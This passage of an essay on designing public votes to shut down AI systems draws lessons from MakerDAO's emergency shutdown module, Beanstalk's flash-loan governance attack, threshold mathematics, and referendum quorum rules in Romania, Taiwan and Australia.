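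One weakness of the module was that the majority could disarm it. Sky's documentation warns that a holder who deposits too few tokens and hopes others will follow gives the majority time to switch the module off. Even an honest majority might do so, to keep out trolls. The documentation therefore advises opponents to gather pledges in secret first. *Emergency Shutdown Module* describes a similar module in another system that avoids this problem by requiring the tokens to be destroyed and the system shut down in a single transaction. Secrecy on this scale would be impossible in a public vote on an AI system, so the rules would have to bar the operator from changing the procedure once a petition has started.

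### Why the number kept rising

MakerDAO first proposed a shutdown threshold of 50,000 MKR, about 5 per cent of the supply. In April 2021 voters raised it to 75,000 MKR. The same package replaced the shutdown module's code and, according to MakerDAO's *Maker Relay 42* (2021), fixed two bugs in the shutdown process. That October Rune Christensen, MakerDAO's founder, suggested doubling the threshold to 150,000 MKR.

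The transcript of a public call, MakerDAO's *Episode 163* (2021), records the argument over Christensen's idea. Niklas Kunkel, a contributor, said that the module protected minorities even if nobody used it, because a majority planning something outrageous had to consider that the minority might shut down the whole system. But the threat would disappear if the required number of votes were too high for any minority to reach, and nobody knew how high that was. Holders voted with only 40,000 to 50,000 MKR in a typical week. Another participant doubted that investment funds could move 150,000 MKR into the module quickly enough to stop an attack.

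The argument for a higher number was that somebody might trigger a shutdown for profit. A short seller borrows an asset, sells it, and hopes to buy it back for less before returning it. Someone who had sold MKR short could destroy enough tokens to trigger a shutdown, wait for the price to collapse, and make more on the short sale than the destroyed tokens had cost.

Voters set the emergency shutdown threshold at 100,000 MKR in February 2022, according to MakerDAO's *Weekly Relay* (2022). A MakerDAO proposal in May raised it to 150,000. In *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, an analysis from that summer, a forum member called AstronautThis calculated what an attack would then cost. At \$1,500 each, 150,000 MKR would cost \$225 million. The attacker could borrow about 110,000 MKR to sell short and would make about \$157 million on them if the price fell to \$75, leaving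 a net loss of \$68 million. On the same figures, an attack would break even at a threshold of 104,500 MKR, so the February threshold would have left the attacker a profit of nearly \$7 million.

These figures are rough. They leave out how much buying so many tokens would raise the price, so they make an attack look cheaper than it was. They also leave out profits from betting against other currencies. A hostile government might not care about the cost.

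AstronautThis found a more basic problem, which no threshold could solve. A holder who learned of a fatal bug would do better to sell MKR than to destroy it to trigger a shutdown. Everybody benefits from a shutdown, but only the depositors lose their MKR, so each holder would rather leave it to the others. A drill would not reveal this problem because holders would have no falling asset to sell. *Forum at a Glance* (nothsa, alec and artem_gordon, 2022) reported an informal poll that July on whether to disable the module.

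Charging for a vote deters frivolous stops and shows that the depositors are serious, but it also puts the whole cost of a justified stop on the people who notice the danger. In a shutdown vote on a public AI system, voting should be free, and the number of signatures required to call the vote can deter frivolous use instead.

MakerDAO kept the module for almost three more years without using it. In March 2023 engineers found that the people who controlled the system could have kept some of their powers after a shutdown. With those powers, they could have rewritten a program that held collateral and stolen the collateral, according to MakerDAO's *Emergency Spell for Emergency Shutdown Governance Vulnerability* (2023). The repair let anyone remove those powers once a shutdown began. An AI shutdown order needs the same provision, since an operator who keeps the passwords can restart or copy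 the system.

In 2024 MakerDAO renamed itself Sky and launched a new token, SKY, to replace MKR. In May 2025 it proposed disabling the shutdown module by setting the number of MKR required for a shutdown to infinity, as part of the move to the new token (Sky, 2025). Sky now lists the module as deprecated. Token holders still vote on the rules, but a minority can no longer stop the system, and an ordinary vote takes effect only after a delay, which was 48 hours at the time of the proposal.

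### Beanstalk's two-thirds rule

Beanstalk, another currency system on Ethereum, had a much higher threshold and still lost its assets to an attacker. Its emergency rule let a proposal take effect one day after publication if two-thirds of the voting power supported it. People gained voting power by depositing assets in the system. On 16 April 2022 the attacker published a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's assets to their own account. The next day they took out about \$1 billion in flash loans, which need no collateral because the borrower must repay them within the same transaction. Depositing the money gave the attacker more than two-thirds of the votes. Within seconds they had passed the proposal, taken the assets and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost about \$182 million, of which the attacker kept around \$80 million.

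A threshold of 90 per cent would only have required a larger loan. The flaw was that the rule counted whoever held votes at that instant. A flash loan couldn't trigger MakerDAO's module, because the module destroys the tokens and the borrower couldn't return them. But MakerDAO's ordinary votes were vulnerable, and CoinDesk reported that a team called BProtocol had used \$7 million of flash-borrowed MKR to swing one its way. MakerDAO's engineers considered making voters leave their tokens in place for at least one block, the few seconds between updates to the blockchain, which would have ruled out flash loans.

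Voters also considered making decisions take effect after 72 hours instead of 12. However, Christopher Mooney recalled on the October 2021 call that an earlier 72-hour delay had come into force days before the market crash of March 2020 and had left MakerDAO unable to adjust its auctions while they failed. Fixing the list of eligible voters before anyone proposes a vote guards against borrowed votes without delaying a shutdown order. For an AI system, it would also exclude accounts and copies created for the vote.

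### Deriving a threshold

MakerDAO set its number by the price of an attack. Where nobody can buy votes, the number can depend on how much damage each kind of error does. Let $p$ be the probability that a system is dangerous, $F$ the cost of a wrongful stop and $M$ the cost of a missed stop. Stopping the system costs $(1-p)F$ on average, and leaving it running costs $pM$. Stopping is therefore better when

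$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If stopping a safe system is as bad as failing to stop a dangerous one, a decision-maker should stop the system when it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If failing to stop a dangerous system is a thousand times worse, a 0.1 per cent probability of danger is enough.

Votes help because they are evidence about $p$. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and almost always right in a large enough group. This is the Condorcet jury theorem. If 101 independent voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

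The theorem takes majority rule as given, but the same assumptions can also tell us which threshold to use. Suppose each of $n$ voters is right with probability $q$, whether the system is dangerous or safe, and $r$ is the probability of danger before anyone votes. If $k$ people vote to stop, the result is $(q/(1-q))^{2k-n}$ times as likely to come from a dangerous system as from a safe one. With $q = 0.6$, each vote to stop multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, and each vote to continue divides them by 1.5. Combining this with the prior odds and the costs, $k$ votes suffice when

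$$(2k-n)\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q} \;\ge\; \ln\frac{(1-r)F}{rM}$$

With 101 voters, $q = 0.6$ and a 1 per cent prior probability of danger, the order needs 57 votes if the two errors are equally bad, because the right-hand side is then $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. If a missed stop is a thousand times worse than a needless one, the order needs 48. The next table shows how often each threshold fails, with a simple majority and a two-thirds rule for comparison.

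| Votes needed to stop | Dangerous system keeps running | Safe system stops |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.4% | 8% |
| 51 (simple majority) | 2% | 2% |
| 57 | 20% | under 0.1% |
| 68 (two-thirds) | 92% | almost never |

The supposedly best threshold misses a fifth of the dangerous systems. It is best only if missing a dangerous system is as bad as stopping a safe one and 99 systems in 100 are safe. In that case, wrongly stopping even 2 per cent of the safe systems would cause far more errors than missing a fifth of the dangerous ones.

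If a missed stop is a thousand times worse than a needless one, a 1 per cent chance of danger is already enough to justify stopping the system without a vote. The vote therefore decides whether to keep the system. With a threshold of 48 votes to stop, it survives only if at least 54 of the 101 voters want to keep it, which is close to a rule under which a system's permission expires unless voters renew it.

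### Why the answer stays near one half

It is surprising that a thousandfold change in costs moves the threshold by only nine votes. Solving the inequality for $k$ gives

$$k \;\ge\; \frac{n}{2} + \frac{\ln\frac{(1-r)F}{rM}}{2\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

The second term does not depend on the number of voters, so with a million voters the two thresholds become 500,006 and 499,998, both effectively one half. If the voters are equally good at recognising danger and safety, about 40 per cent will vote to stop a safe system and about 60 per cent will vote to stop a dangerous one. In a large electorate the result will be very close to one of these figures, so a threshold halfway between them separates the two cases almost perfectly, however harmful each kind of error would be.

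The threshold also depends on the prior $r$, which should be the probability of danger once something has triggered the vote. That is presumably higher than for an AI system picked at random. If the trigger is an incident that raises $r$ to 10 per cent, the threshold for 101 voters with equal costs falls from 57 to 54. At the original $r$, if each of the 101 voters is right 51 per cent of the time, even a unanimous vote for shutdown would raise the probability of danger to just 36 per cent or so. But a million such voters would need only 58 votes more than half.

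### When the model gives the wrong answer

The assumption that votes are independent is the least realistic, because voters read the same newspapers and may ask the same chatbot. Suppose that a single official report dominates the campaign and is right 95 per cent of the time. If the report concludes that the system is dangerous, 60 per cent of voters choose to stop it, compared with 40 per cent if it concludes that the system is safe. A million votes then provide no information beyond the report's conclusion. A 60 per cent vote to stop multiplies the odds of danger by 19, which raises a prior probability of 1 per cent to about 16 per cent. If wrongly stopping the system and wrongly keeping it running are equally harmful, that does not justify a stop, and another million voters would not help. Several independent investigations would improve the decision more than a higher threshold or a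 bigger turnout.

The answer of one half also depends on voters being equally accurate in both directions. If a fault is hard to notice, perhaps only 40 per cent of people would vote to stop a dangerous system and 10 per cent would vote to stop a safe one. Each vote to stop is then strong evidence of danger, and with 101 voters, a 1 per cent prior and both kinds of error equally harmful, 26 votes are enough. If people are easily alarmed, so that 90 per cent would stop a dangerous system and 60 per cent a safe one, 81 votes are needed. The model can therefore support a threshold well below half or a large supermajority, depending on which way voters lean, and designers would need to know this in advance. They could perhaps learn it from earlier votes, but no country has held any such votes.

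A sensible voter may also vote against their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, studied juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, so a juror who wants the right verdict should consider what those votes would imply about the defendant's guilt. Suppose a panel of twelve must be unanimous to stop an AI system, with $q = 0.6$ and a prior of 10 per cent, and one member's own evidence suggests that the system is safe. If the other eleven vote honestly, that member's vote matters only when eleven pieces of evidence point to danger and one to safety, which makes the probability of danger about 86 per cent. The member should therefore vote to stop. But the others can reason the same way, and if they do, their votes no longer reveal their own evidence.

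Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that, with voters like these, a unanimity rule keeps convicting some innocent people however large the jury grows, while under any fixed threshold short of unanimity both kinds of error shrink towards zero. A two-thirds rule, which fails 92 per cent of the time in the table, can work with strategic voters because they offset the high threshold by voting to stop on weaker evidence. A small expert panel might do this, but millions of ordinary voters, each with almost no chance of deciding the result, seem unlikely to. A procedure that relied on them to vote against their own judgement would also be hard to defend in public. Talking before the vote would help a panel more, because members could tell each other what they know.

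The model also assumes that everyone wants the same thing and that some voters have the facts wrong, a limit that no choice of $q$ can fix. The pensioners in the winter example may know exactly how dangerous the system is and still want to keep it, because it pays them and others bear the risk. Their votes would then reflect their interests, so the case for counting those votes equally has to rest on fairness.

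### A stop anyone can order and a veto anyone can use

Letting any single person stop the system would reduce missed stops, but the system would probably be stopped too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, the one who takes it will usually be the one who most overestimates its benefits. The highest estimate is likely to rise with the number of people, so the action happens too often even if their estimates are right on average. Bostrom and his coauthors recommend that each person take into account that others with the same power have chosen not to act.

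Letting any one overseer veto a stop has the opposite effect. Critch and Krueger considered both arrangements. Suppose ten overseers are each right nine times in ten, and 1 per cent of systems are dangerous. If any one of them can order a stop, they will stop 65 per cent of safe systems, whereas if any one can block a stop, they will leave 65 per cent of dangerous systems running. The veto does less expected damage if the harm from a missed stop ($M$) is less than 99 times the harm from a wrongful one ($F$). Above that ratio, the individual power to stop does less.

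Both rules are much worse than one in between. If six of the ten must agree, they wrongly stop about one safe system in 7,000 and miss about one dangerous system in 600. The best reason to let one person stop a system is speed, since reaching six people may take hours. Under MakerDAO's early plans, voters could appoint "Emergency Oracles" to watch for attacks, and each could trigger a shutdown alone. For an AI system, a single official's order could lapse after a few days unless a larger group confirmed it, which would limit the harm from a mistaken stop. The official could still give the order again every week, so the rules should also limit repeat orders.

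### For and against supermajorities

Many constitutions and company charters require a two-thirds or three-fifths majority for grave decisions, and switching off a national AI system would be one. In *Counting the Many* (2014), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues against supermajority rules. They spread partly as a workable substitute for unanimity, as when the medieval church began to elect popes by two-thirds. Schwartzberg objects that they give people's judgements unequal weight. Under a two-thirds rule, one vote to keep the system running cancels two votes to stop it. Counting votes equally respects every voter as competent to judge, and a higher threshold shows less of that respect to those who want change.

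Supporters of supermajority rules often reply that these rules protect minorities. Schwartzberg answers that they protect whichever minority prefers the status quo, vulnerable or not. In the winter example, suppose the two dark districts have 5 per cent of the electors and all of them vote to stop the system. Under majority rule they need the support of about 47 per cent of everyone else. Under a two-thirds rule they need about 65 per cent, so the minority that gains protection is the company and its most satisfied customers.

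Stability is a better argument for requiring more than a bare majority. If 50.1 per cent vote to stop a system in March and 50.1 per cent vote to restart it in May, hospitals that rely on it have to change over twice because of a few thousand votes. Requiring a larger majority would prevent this, but a restart should need as large a majority as a stop.

A high threshold does not create a large majority, though a large majority may make a shutdown order more credible. The narrow result in Bolivia, for example, was easier for the president to defy than a landslide would have been. If 60 per cent vote to stop and the law requires two-thirds, the operator has to keep running a system that most voters have just chosen to switch off, relying on engineers and police who know the result. Enforcing that outcome may be harder than enforcing a shutdown approved by a narrow majority.

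Schwartzberg prefers making majorities slow down and deliberate to letting a minority overrule them. For a shutdown, a simple majority could suspend the system, and a second simple-majority vote some weeks later could decide whether it stays off. The delay would give a passing panic time to fade and investigators time to report. A few weeks without the system may be tolerable if it is a chatbot but dangerous if it runs a power grid and no successor is ready. A later section covers the thresholds for changing the procedure itself.

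## Romania in 2012 and Taiwan in 2025: what turnout rules do

A majority or two-thirds threshold counts only the people who vote. If 6 per cent of electors vote to switch off a hospital system and 4 per cent vote to keep it, the order has a 60 per cent majority even though 90 per cent of electors did not vote. Lawmakers add quorums to guard against this. But a badly chosen quorum lets the losing side win by staying at home, which is how President Traian Băsescu of Romania kept his job in July 2012.

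### How Băsescu stayed in office

Romania's parliament can suspend a president for serious violations of the constitution, and a referendum on whether to remove the president must follow within 30 days. Parliament first suspended Băsescu in April 2007, and voters kept him by three to one. Turnout was only 44 per cent, but that didn't matter, because parliament had dropped the quorum two weeks before the vote.

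In May 2012 a coalition led by Victor Ponta, the prime minister, took control of parliament. Ponta and Băsescu soon quarrelled over which of them should represent the country at a European summit. The next events followed quickly, according to the chronology in the Venice Commission's *On the Compatibility with Constitutional Principles and the Rule of Law* (2012), an opinion from the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law:

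- On 3 July the coalition removed the speakers of both chambers and the ombudsman, the only official who could directly challenge emergency decrees in the Constitutional Court.
- On 4 July the government issued a decree that took away the court's power to review parliament's decisions.
- On 5 July another decree changed the rule for removing a president. Until then, more than half of all registered electors had to vote for removal. The decree required only a majority of the valid votes, whatever the turnout.
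- On 6 July parliament suspended Băsescu and set the referendum for 29 July. It had given the court 24 hours for an advisory opinion, which did not find that he had committed a serious offence.
- On 10 July the court accepted the simple majority but ruled that at least half of the electors still had to vote.

Parliament voted 256 to 114 to suspend Băsescu, according to JURIST's *Romania presidential referendum fails for lack of minimum voter turnout* (2012). Ponta's side at first dismissed the court's ruling on turnout, then accepted it under strong international criticism. Băsescu, who had been asking people to vote against what he called a coup, then told his supporters to boycott the referendum, as Dumbrava recounts in *The Politics of Electoral Statistics in Romania*.

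| | May 2007 | July 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes to remove | 2,013,099 | 7,403,836 |
| Votes to keep | 6,059,315 | 943,375 |
| Turnout | 44.45% | 46.24% |
| Participation quorum | None | 50% |
| Result | He stayed | He stayed |

The 2012 referendum fell about 687,000 voters short of the quorum. 5.1 million fewer people voted to keep Băsescu than in 2007. If one in seven of them had voted to keep him again, turnout would have passed 50 per cent and he would have lost his job. If all of them had, he would have lost by 55 per cent to 45. Some had probably turned against him over his support for spending cuts, and others may have been on holiday. The figures don't show why they stayed away, because the count doesn't distinguish boycotters from people who don't care.

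The coalition then disputed the size of the roll, which listed 18.3 million people. Ponta said that only 15 million lived in Romania and that the other three million were abroad or dead. On a roll of 15 million, turnout would have been 56 per cent. Removing 1.4 million names, or 7.5 per cent of the roll, would have been enough to make the vote valid. The roll relied on information from before the 2011 census, according to Romania Insider's *Referendum electoral rolls to be made public after examination* (2012). The interior ministry doubted the data and said that local authorities were responsible for updating the roll. Dumbrava mentions a single flat in Bucharest with 3,600 registered tenants.

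Ponta also subtracted 1.6 million ethnic Hungarians, arguing that they had not voted. Dumbrava calls this unacceptable and argues that the court had to use the official roll, whatever its faults. That seems right, because politicians who can shorten the roll after the count can choose the result. In Western Sahara, by contrast, the dispute over the roll came before anyone had voted.

On 21 August the court ruled six to three that the referendum was invalid, and Băsescu returned to office. Selejan-Guţan (2012), in *The Illusion of the Romanian Constitution*, points out that in July the judges had described voting as an act of civic responsibility, but three weeks later they accepted not voting as a form of political expression. The constitution had no rule for an invalid compulsory referendum, which Selejan-Guţan takes to mean that its drafters never intended a quorum to void one.

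The Venice Commission dislikes turnout quorums but thought Romania had to respect the one in force. Its main complaint was that politicians had changed the rules in 2007 and 2012 when a vote was imminent. Voters are unlikely to accept a result as fair if one side chose the rule after seeing the polls.

In 2007 the court held that dismissing a president is a penalty for serious offences, so the majority that elected a president need not be enough to remove one. That argument applies poorly to AI systems, because people may want to stop one for reasons other than punishment, such as when a better system is available or when it has a fault that nobody understands.

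### Why staying at home can beat voting

Suppose there are 100 electors. Forty-five want to remove an official, 10 want to keep the official, and the other 45 don't care and won't vote. Removal requires a simple majority and a participation quorum of 50. If both sides vote, turnout is 55 and removal passes by 45 to 10. If the 10 opponents of removal stay home, turnout drops to 45 and removal fails for lack of a quorum.

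More generally, let $y$ be the share of electors who want removal, $n$ the share who want to prevent it, and $Q$ the participation quorum. If all the supporters of removal vote, the opponents gain by staying at home whenever

$$n < y < Q \le y + n$$

This fails the participation test that Bachmann and colleagues apply to voting rules. It also means that a complete boycott by opponents makes a participation quorum much stricter, because the supporters then have to reach $Q$ by themselves. Romania's court had allowed parliament to drop the rule that half of all electors must vote for removal, but the boycott brought back nearly the same requirement.

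Under an approval quorum of 25, the same 45 votes remove the official whether or not the 10 take part. Romania's 7.4 million votes for removal would have met a 25 per cent approval quorum, which was about 4.6 million votes. The dead and the emigrants on the roll would not have mattered, because 7.4 million votes would have been enough on any roll of up to 29.6 million names. The level of the quorum matters as well as the type. An approval quorum of one half, which Romania had until July 2012, would have required about 9.1 million votes for removal and kept Băsescu in office, as the boycott did.

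A boycott can also backfire. Suppose 52 of 100 electors want to keep an AI system, 42 want to stop it, and the participation quorum is 40. If the 52 stay home because they expect turnout to miss the quorum, but all 42 opponents vote, the shutdown order passes even though a majority opposed it.

Boycotts also weaken the secret ballot. Nearly nine in ten people who voted in Romania's 2012 referendum voted to remove the president, so anyone who saw a neighbour walk into a polling station could guess how the neighbour was voting. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010) warn of this danger in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes*. It would be greater in a vote on an AI system that runs a city's buses or phone network, since the operator could have records of who went to the polls.

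### Theory and evidence on quorums

Boycotts of this kind are usually organised. *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) models a contest between two parties, one for a reform and one for the status quo. Each party decides how much to spend on getting its supporters to the polls, without knowing exactly how many it has. In the paper's worked example, the two sides are evenly matched and value winning equally.

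| Participation quorum | Who campaigns | Expected turnout | Chance that the reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or up to 16% | Both sides | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | Reformers only | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | Reformers only | 35% | 43% |
| Above 49% | Nobody | 0% | 0% |

With a quorum of 40 per cent, expected turnout is 35 per cent. Without the quorum it would have been 50. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the quorum paradox: a rule meant to guarantee a high turnout can produce a low one. The 25 per cent row is perhaps more surprising, because there the quorum helps the reformers. The status quo party saves its money and hopes for a low turnout, but the reformers then have a better than even chance of reaching the quorum alone. (The zero in the last row comes from assuming that nobody votes unless a party mobilises them. Real turnout would be low but not zero.)

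One recommendation is to set any participation quorum below half the turnout that the designers want. For example, a country that wants 40 per cent of its electors to vote should set the quorum at about 12 per cent. The party that favours the status quo would then still have a reason to campaign whenever enough people cared about the question.

Under a turnout quorum, a measure can fail because a few of its opponents don't vote. From 1997, Oregon required 50 per cent turnout for local votes on property taxes. Herrera and Mattozzi cite a count of 1,117 such measures, of which 141 failed because of the quorum. Half of those 141 would have passed if just enough extra people had voted to meet the quorum, even if all of them had voted No.

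A larger set of referendums shows the same pattern. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout*, studied all the referendums held from 1970 to 2007 in countries then in the European Union. Their 2008 working paper found that a participation quorum raises abstention by more than ten percentage points. Countries did not adopt quorums at random, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap, but its direction matches the theory's prediction.

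It is less clear whether an approval quorum solves the problem. Maniquet and Morelli (2013), in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*, say that it does. They model individual voters, none of whom knows exactly how many others will vote. Under a participation quorum, a status quo supporter's No vote might block the reform by creating a tie, or it might bring turnout up to the quorum and let the reform through. They prove that the second is more likely, even when people expect the referendum to reach the quorum. Under an approval quorum, a No vote can never help the reform, so supporters of the status quo have no reason to withhold one.

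Their main examples come from Italy, where campaigners have often urged people to abstain instead of arguing against a proposal. In 2005 the Catholic bishops encouraged people to stay away from a referendum on fertility treatment and embryo research. About a quarter of eligible voters took part. Some 88 per cent of them wanted to remove limits on research, but the limits stayed because turnout was too low.

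Herrera and Mattozzi report that their results apply equally to approval quorums. Maniquet and Morelli trace the disagreement to who makes the decisions in each model. A party that spends money on turnout may save it under either rule if it expects the reformers to fall short on their own, but an individual already at the polling station has no such reason to abstain. Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko (2023), in *Approval vs. Participation Quorums*, use a third kind of model, in which voting takes effort for each individual. Supporters of the status quo again abstain strategically in some of its stable outcomes.

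The Venice Commission advises against both participation quorums and approval quorums. Its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) bases the case against participation quorums on an example in which 48 per cent are in favour, 5 per cent are against and 47 per cent plan to abstain. The 5 per cent can win by staying at home. The commission's earlier code opposed approval quorums because a proposal may win a majority of votes and still fail, leaving a difficult political situation. But the commission accepts an approval quorum on matters of fundamental constitutional significance. Whether switching off a national AI system would qualify is debatable. It probably should if the system runs the courts or the grid, and probably not if it answers questions about parking permits.

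### Taiwan's quarter rule

Taiwan has used both a participation quorum and an approval quorum for recall votes, which let electors remove a legislator or mayor before the end of a term. At one time a recall failed unless half of the district's electors voted. In November 2016 the legislature replaced this participation quorum with a lower approval quorum. A recall now has three stages (Verfassungsblog, 2025). One per cent of the district's electors must sign a first petition, and 10 per cent must sign a second. In the vote itself, Yes votes must outnumber No votes and come from at least a quarter of the district's electors.

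Voters in Kaohsiung removed their mayor, Han Kuo-yu of the Kuomintang (KMT), under the new rule in June 2020. Han had run for president within about a year of becoming mayor, and critics accused him of neglecting the city. He told his supporters not to vote. On a turnout of 42 per cent, 939,090 people voted to recall him and 25,051 voted to keep him. The law required 574,996 Yes votes, so Han lost his post. Under the old rule he would have kept it, as Băsescu did.

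Five years later the KMT was the target of recalls. In the 2024 elections the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) won the presidency but fell six seats short of a legislative majority. The KMT and a smaller ally used their majority to pass laws that, according to International IDEA's *Opposition legislators face massive civil society driven recall votes* (2025), paralysed the Constitutional Court and led to unprecedented budget cuts. Civil society groups responded with recall petitions, which forced votes on 31 of the KMT's 52 legislators, 24 on 26 July 2025 and seven on 23 August.

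All 31 legislators facing recall in Taiwan kept their seats. In the July votes, No beat Yes in every district, so the approval quorum did not affect any result. The Global Taiwan Institute argues that the recall campaign's message about resisting China did not persuade people who had deliberately elected a president from one party and a legislature led by another.

The quorum did decide a different vote on 23 August, a national referendum on whether the Maanshan nuclear plant, whose last reactor had shut down that May, should operate again if the authorities found no safety problems. Yes won by 4.3 million votes to 1.5 million, but the proposal failed because the law required 5 million Yes votes, a quarter of the national roll. The Venice Commission had warned about this awkward outcome. An approval quorum favours keeping a machine in its current state, whether it is running or stopped. If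 a population stopped an AI system by vote and the rules required a quarter of electors to approve a restart, three-to-one support among those who voted might not be enough.

These votes give some support to both sides of the theoretical argument. Few opponents turned out in Kaohsiung or in the nuclear referendum, which fits Herrera and Mattozzi's claim that an approval quorum can also discourage campaigning. But Han was not helped by his supporters staying at home. An approval quorum may not produce a high turnout or protect the secrecy of the ballot (97 per cent of Kaohsiung's valid votes were for recall), but it does stop a minority from defeating a proposal just by not voting.

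### Petitions as a weapon

A petition lets people call a vote without permission from the officials or company they want to stop. People can also use one to harass an incumbent. The KMT called the 2025 recalls an attempt to undo the previous year's election, and tried to organise recalls of its own. Legislators on both sides had threatened each other with recall campaigns since the winter.

The requirement for signatures from 10 per cent of electors did not prevent this, because a party with 40 per cent support in a district can usually collect them. The number of signatures depends more on how well a campaign is organised than on how strong its case is. An AI company could pay people to collect signatures against a competitor's system, and even a failed petition would force hospitals to prepare for an outage. A procedure could ban competitors from funding petitions, or at least require organisers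 to disclose their funding.

Incumbents can also abuse the obvious remedy, which is to raise the number of signatures. In December 2024 the KMT and its ally passed a law requiring everyone who signs a recall petition to supply a copy of their identity card. It carried penalties of up to five years in prison, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The Cabinet objected that the changes were "difficult to implement", but the legislature upheld them by 60 votes to 51. They took effect in February 2025, after the campaigns had begun. Many of the legislators who voted for the law were about to face those petitions.

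The KMT had earlier considered a much higher bar for the recall vote itself, requiring more Yes votes than the official had won when elected. The quarter rule still applied to the 2025 votes. The legislature amended the act again in June 2026, but Focus Taiwan's *Legislature eases candidacy restrictions for some offenders* (2026) describes changes to who may stand for office.

Identity checks are useful because signatures are easy to forge. But a petition, unlike a ballot, is not secret. People who signed one against a system that pays pensions would be giving their names and identity numbers to a government that uses the system. An electoral commission could check the signatures and publish only the total, and the law could forbid it to share the names with the operator.

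### Limits on repeat votes

Taiwan also bars recalls during an official's first year and, after a failed vote, for the rest of that term. Without some limit, a determined minority could keep calling votes until one went its way. Suppose voters reject a dangerous AI system 80 per cent of the time and a sound one 10 per cent of the time, and that each vote is independent. Over five votes, the chance of stopping a sound system at least once would be 41 per cent. Two votes would raise the chance of stopping a dangerous one from 80 to 96 per cent, so a second vote can be worthwhile. In practice the same people would vote each time for much the same reasons, so both figures would rise more slowly.

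An operator who expected trouble could exploit these limits by having friends organise an early petition while the system was still popular, winning the vote, and being safe for the rest of the term. A ban that lasts for years also makes less sense for software than for a legislator, because the operator may retrain the model a month after the vote, and the electors will then have approved a system that no longer exists.

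A better limit might bar new petitions for, say, a year unless an incident of a stated severity occurs or the operator makes a major change to the system. Independent inspectors would have to decide whether either had happened, because the operator could otherwise call every change minor.

Even a strict limit on repeat recalls may not end a feud. In 2020 Chen Po-wei won a seat in Taichung that Yen Kuan-heng had held. Voters recalled Chen in October 2021. Yen later won the seat back and faced a recall vote himself on 23 August 2025 (Central Election Commission, 2025), which he survived. The law treated the two recalls as separate because they targeted different people. Companies could exploit the same gap in reverse by renaming a system after every vote, so the limit should apply to the system that does the job, whatever its name.

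### A shutdown vote at short notice

Taiwan's election commission announced the July recall votes on 3 July, 23 days before polling day. Romania also had 23 days between the president's suspension and the referendum. That seems about as fast as a country can organise a vote, but Taiwan's campaigners had already spent five months on their petitions. A decision to shut down a dangerous AI system could not wait five months, so an emergency vote needs a trigger other than signatures, such as an incident that inspectors have confirmed.

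Low turnout would be a problem. *Why Is Participation Low in Referendums* reports that referendums around the world attract far fewer voters than candidate elections, and short notice would presumably reduce turnout further. Suppose 50 of every 100 eligible voters want to stop the system, 25 want to keep it and 25 don't care. The result then depends on how many of the 75 who care manage to vote.

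| Share who manage to vote | Votes to stop | Votes to keep | Participation quorum of 50 | Approval quorum of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 20 | Passes, unless opponents of the order stay at home | Passes |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | Fails | Passes |
| 40% | 20 | 10 | Fails | Fails |

In every row, the electors favor stopping the system by two to one. The participation quorum blocks the order in two of the three rows even if nobody boycotts, and a boycott would block it in the third. The approval quorum does better but still blocks the order when turnout is very low. In the winter example, the people with the strongest reasons to vote live in two districts without power, where the polling stations may be dark and the trams may not be running.

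A participation quorum would also give the operator more ways to affect the outcome. Suppose the system schedules public transport, and a fault or a deliberate decision cancels buses nationwide on polling day. If this keeps the same proportion of the order's supporters and opponents at home, it doesn't change the result under a simple majority, but it can defeat the order under a participation quorum. An approval quorum is also vulnerable, but less so, because the operator has to keep enough supporters at home to bring their votes below a quarter of the electoral roll.

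One way to reduce the risk is to lower the approval quorum for a temporary stop. With a quorum of 15 per cent, the order would pass in all three rows, and a small group still could not switch off the hospitals while other voters were not paying attention. The system could then stay off until a second vote with a quorum of 25 per cent, held on the same day as a national or local election if one is near. In August 2026, Taiwan's legislature approved three more referendum proposals, one of them again on nuclear policy, which made it possible to hold them with the local elections on 28 November. Holding the votes together makes a quorum easier to reach, but it also lets whoever sets the date affect the result.

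Whatever the quorum, the electoral commission should close the roll before voting starts and announce the exact number of Yes votes required. Kaohsiung's electors knew that the number was 574,996, and nobody could lower it afterwards by removing dead people from the roll. The rules should also state what happens if a vote misses the quorum. If the system is already off, they could keep it off for a fixed period and require a second vote before the period ends. If that vote also missed the quorum, a system with a standing permission would restart by default, and one whose permission had expired would stay off.

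## Australia in 1999: who writes the question

A fair roll, threshold and quorum help little if the ballot leaves out the option most people want. In November 1999 Australians voted on whether to replace the British monarch as their head of state with a president appointed by parliament. Voting is compulsory, so 95 per cent of electors took part, and about 55 per cent of them voted No. Yet in a survey just afterwards, only 24 per cent said they preferred the monarchy.

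### How the Convention chose a model

Queen Elizabeth II was Australia's head of state, and a governor-general, appointed on the prime minister's advice, carried out her duties. In 1975 a governor-general dismissed an elected government. *Elite division and voter confusion* (Higley and McAllister, 2002) traces the modern republican movement to that crisis. Paul Keating, a Labor prime minister, took up the republican cause in the early 1990s. John Howard, who led the conservative coalition, wanted to keep the monarchy, but his own members of parliament disagreed about it. To keep the issue out of the 1996 election, which he won, Howard promised to hold a convention on it. If the convention clearly supported one republican model, he would put that model to a referendum before the end of 1999.

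The convention met in Canberra in February 1998 with 152 delegates. Half had won seats in a voluntary postal ballot, in which 47 per cent of eligible Australians voted, and the government appointed the rest, according to the electoral commission in the AEC's *1999 Referendum Report and Statistics* (2011). They considered four ways of choosing a president:

- Model A: parliament would shortlist at least three candidates by a two-thirds majority, and the people would elect one.
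- Model B: the people would elect the president from candidates who had each collected signatures from 1 per cent of voters, about 120,000 people.
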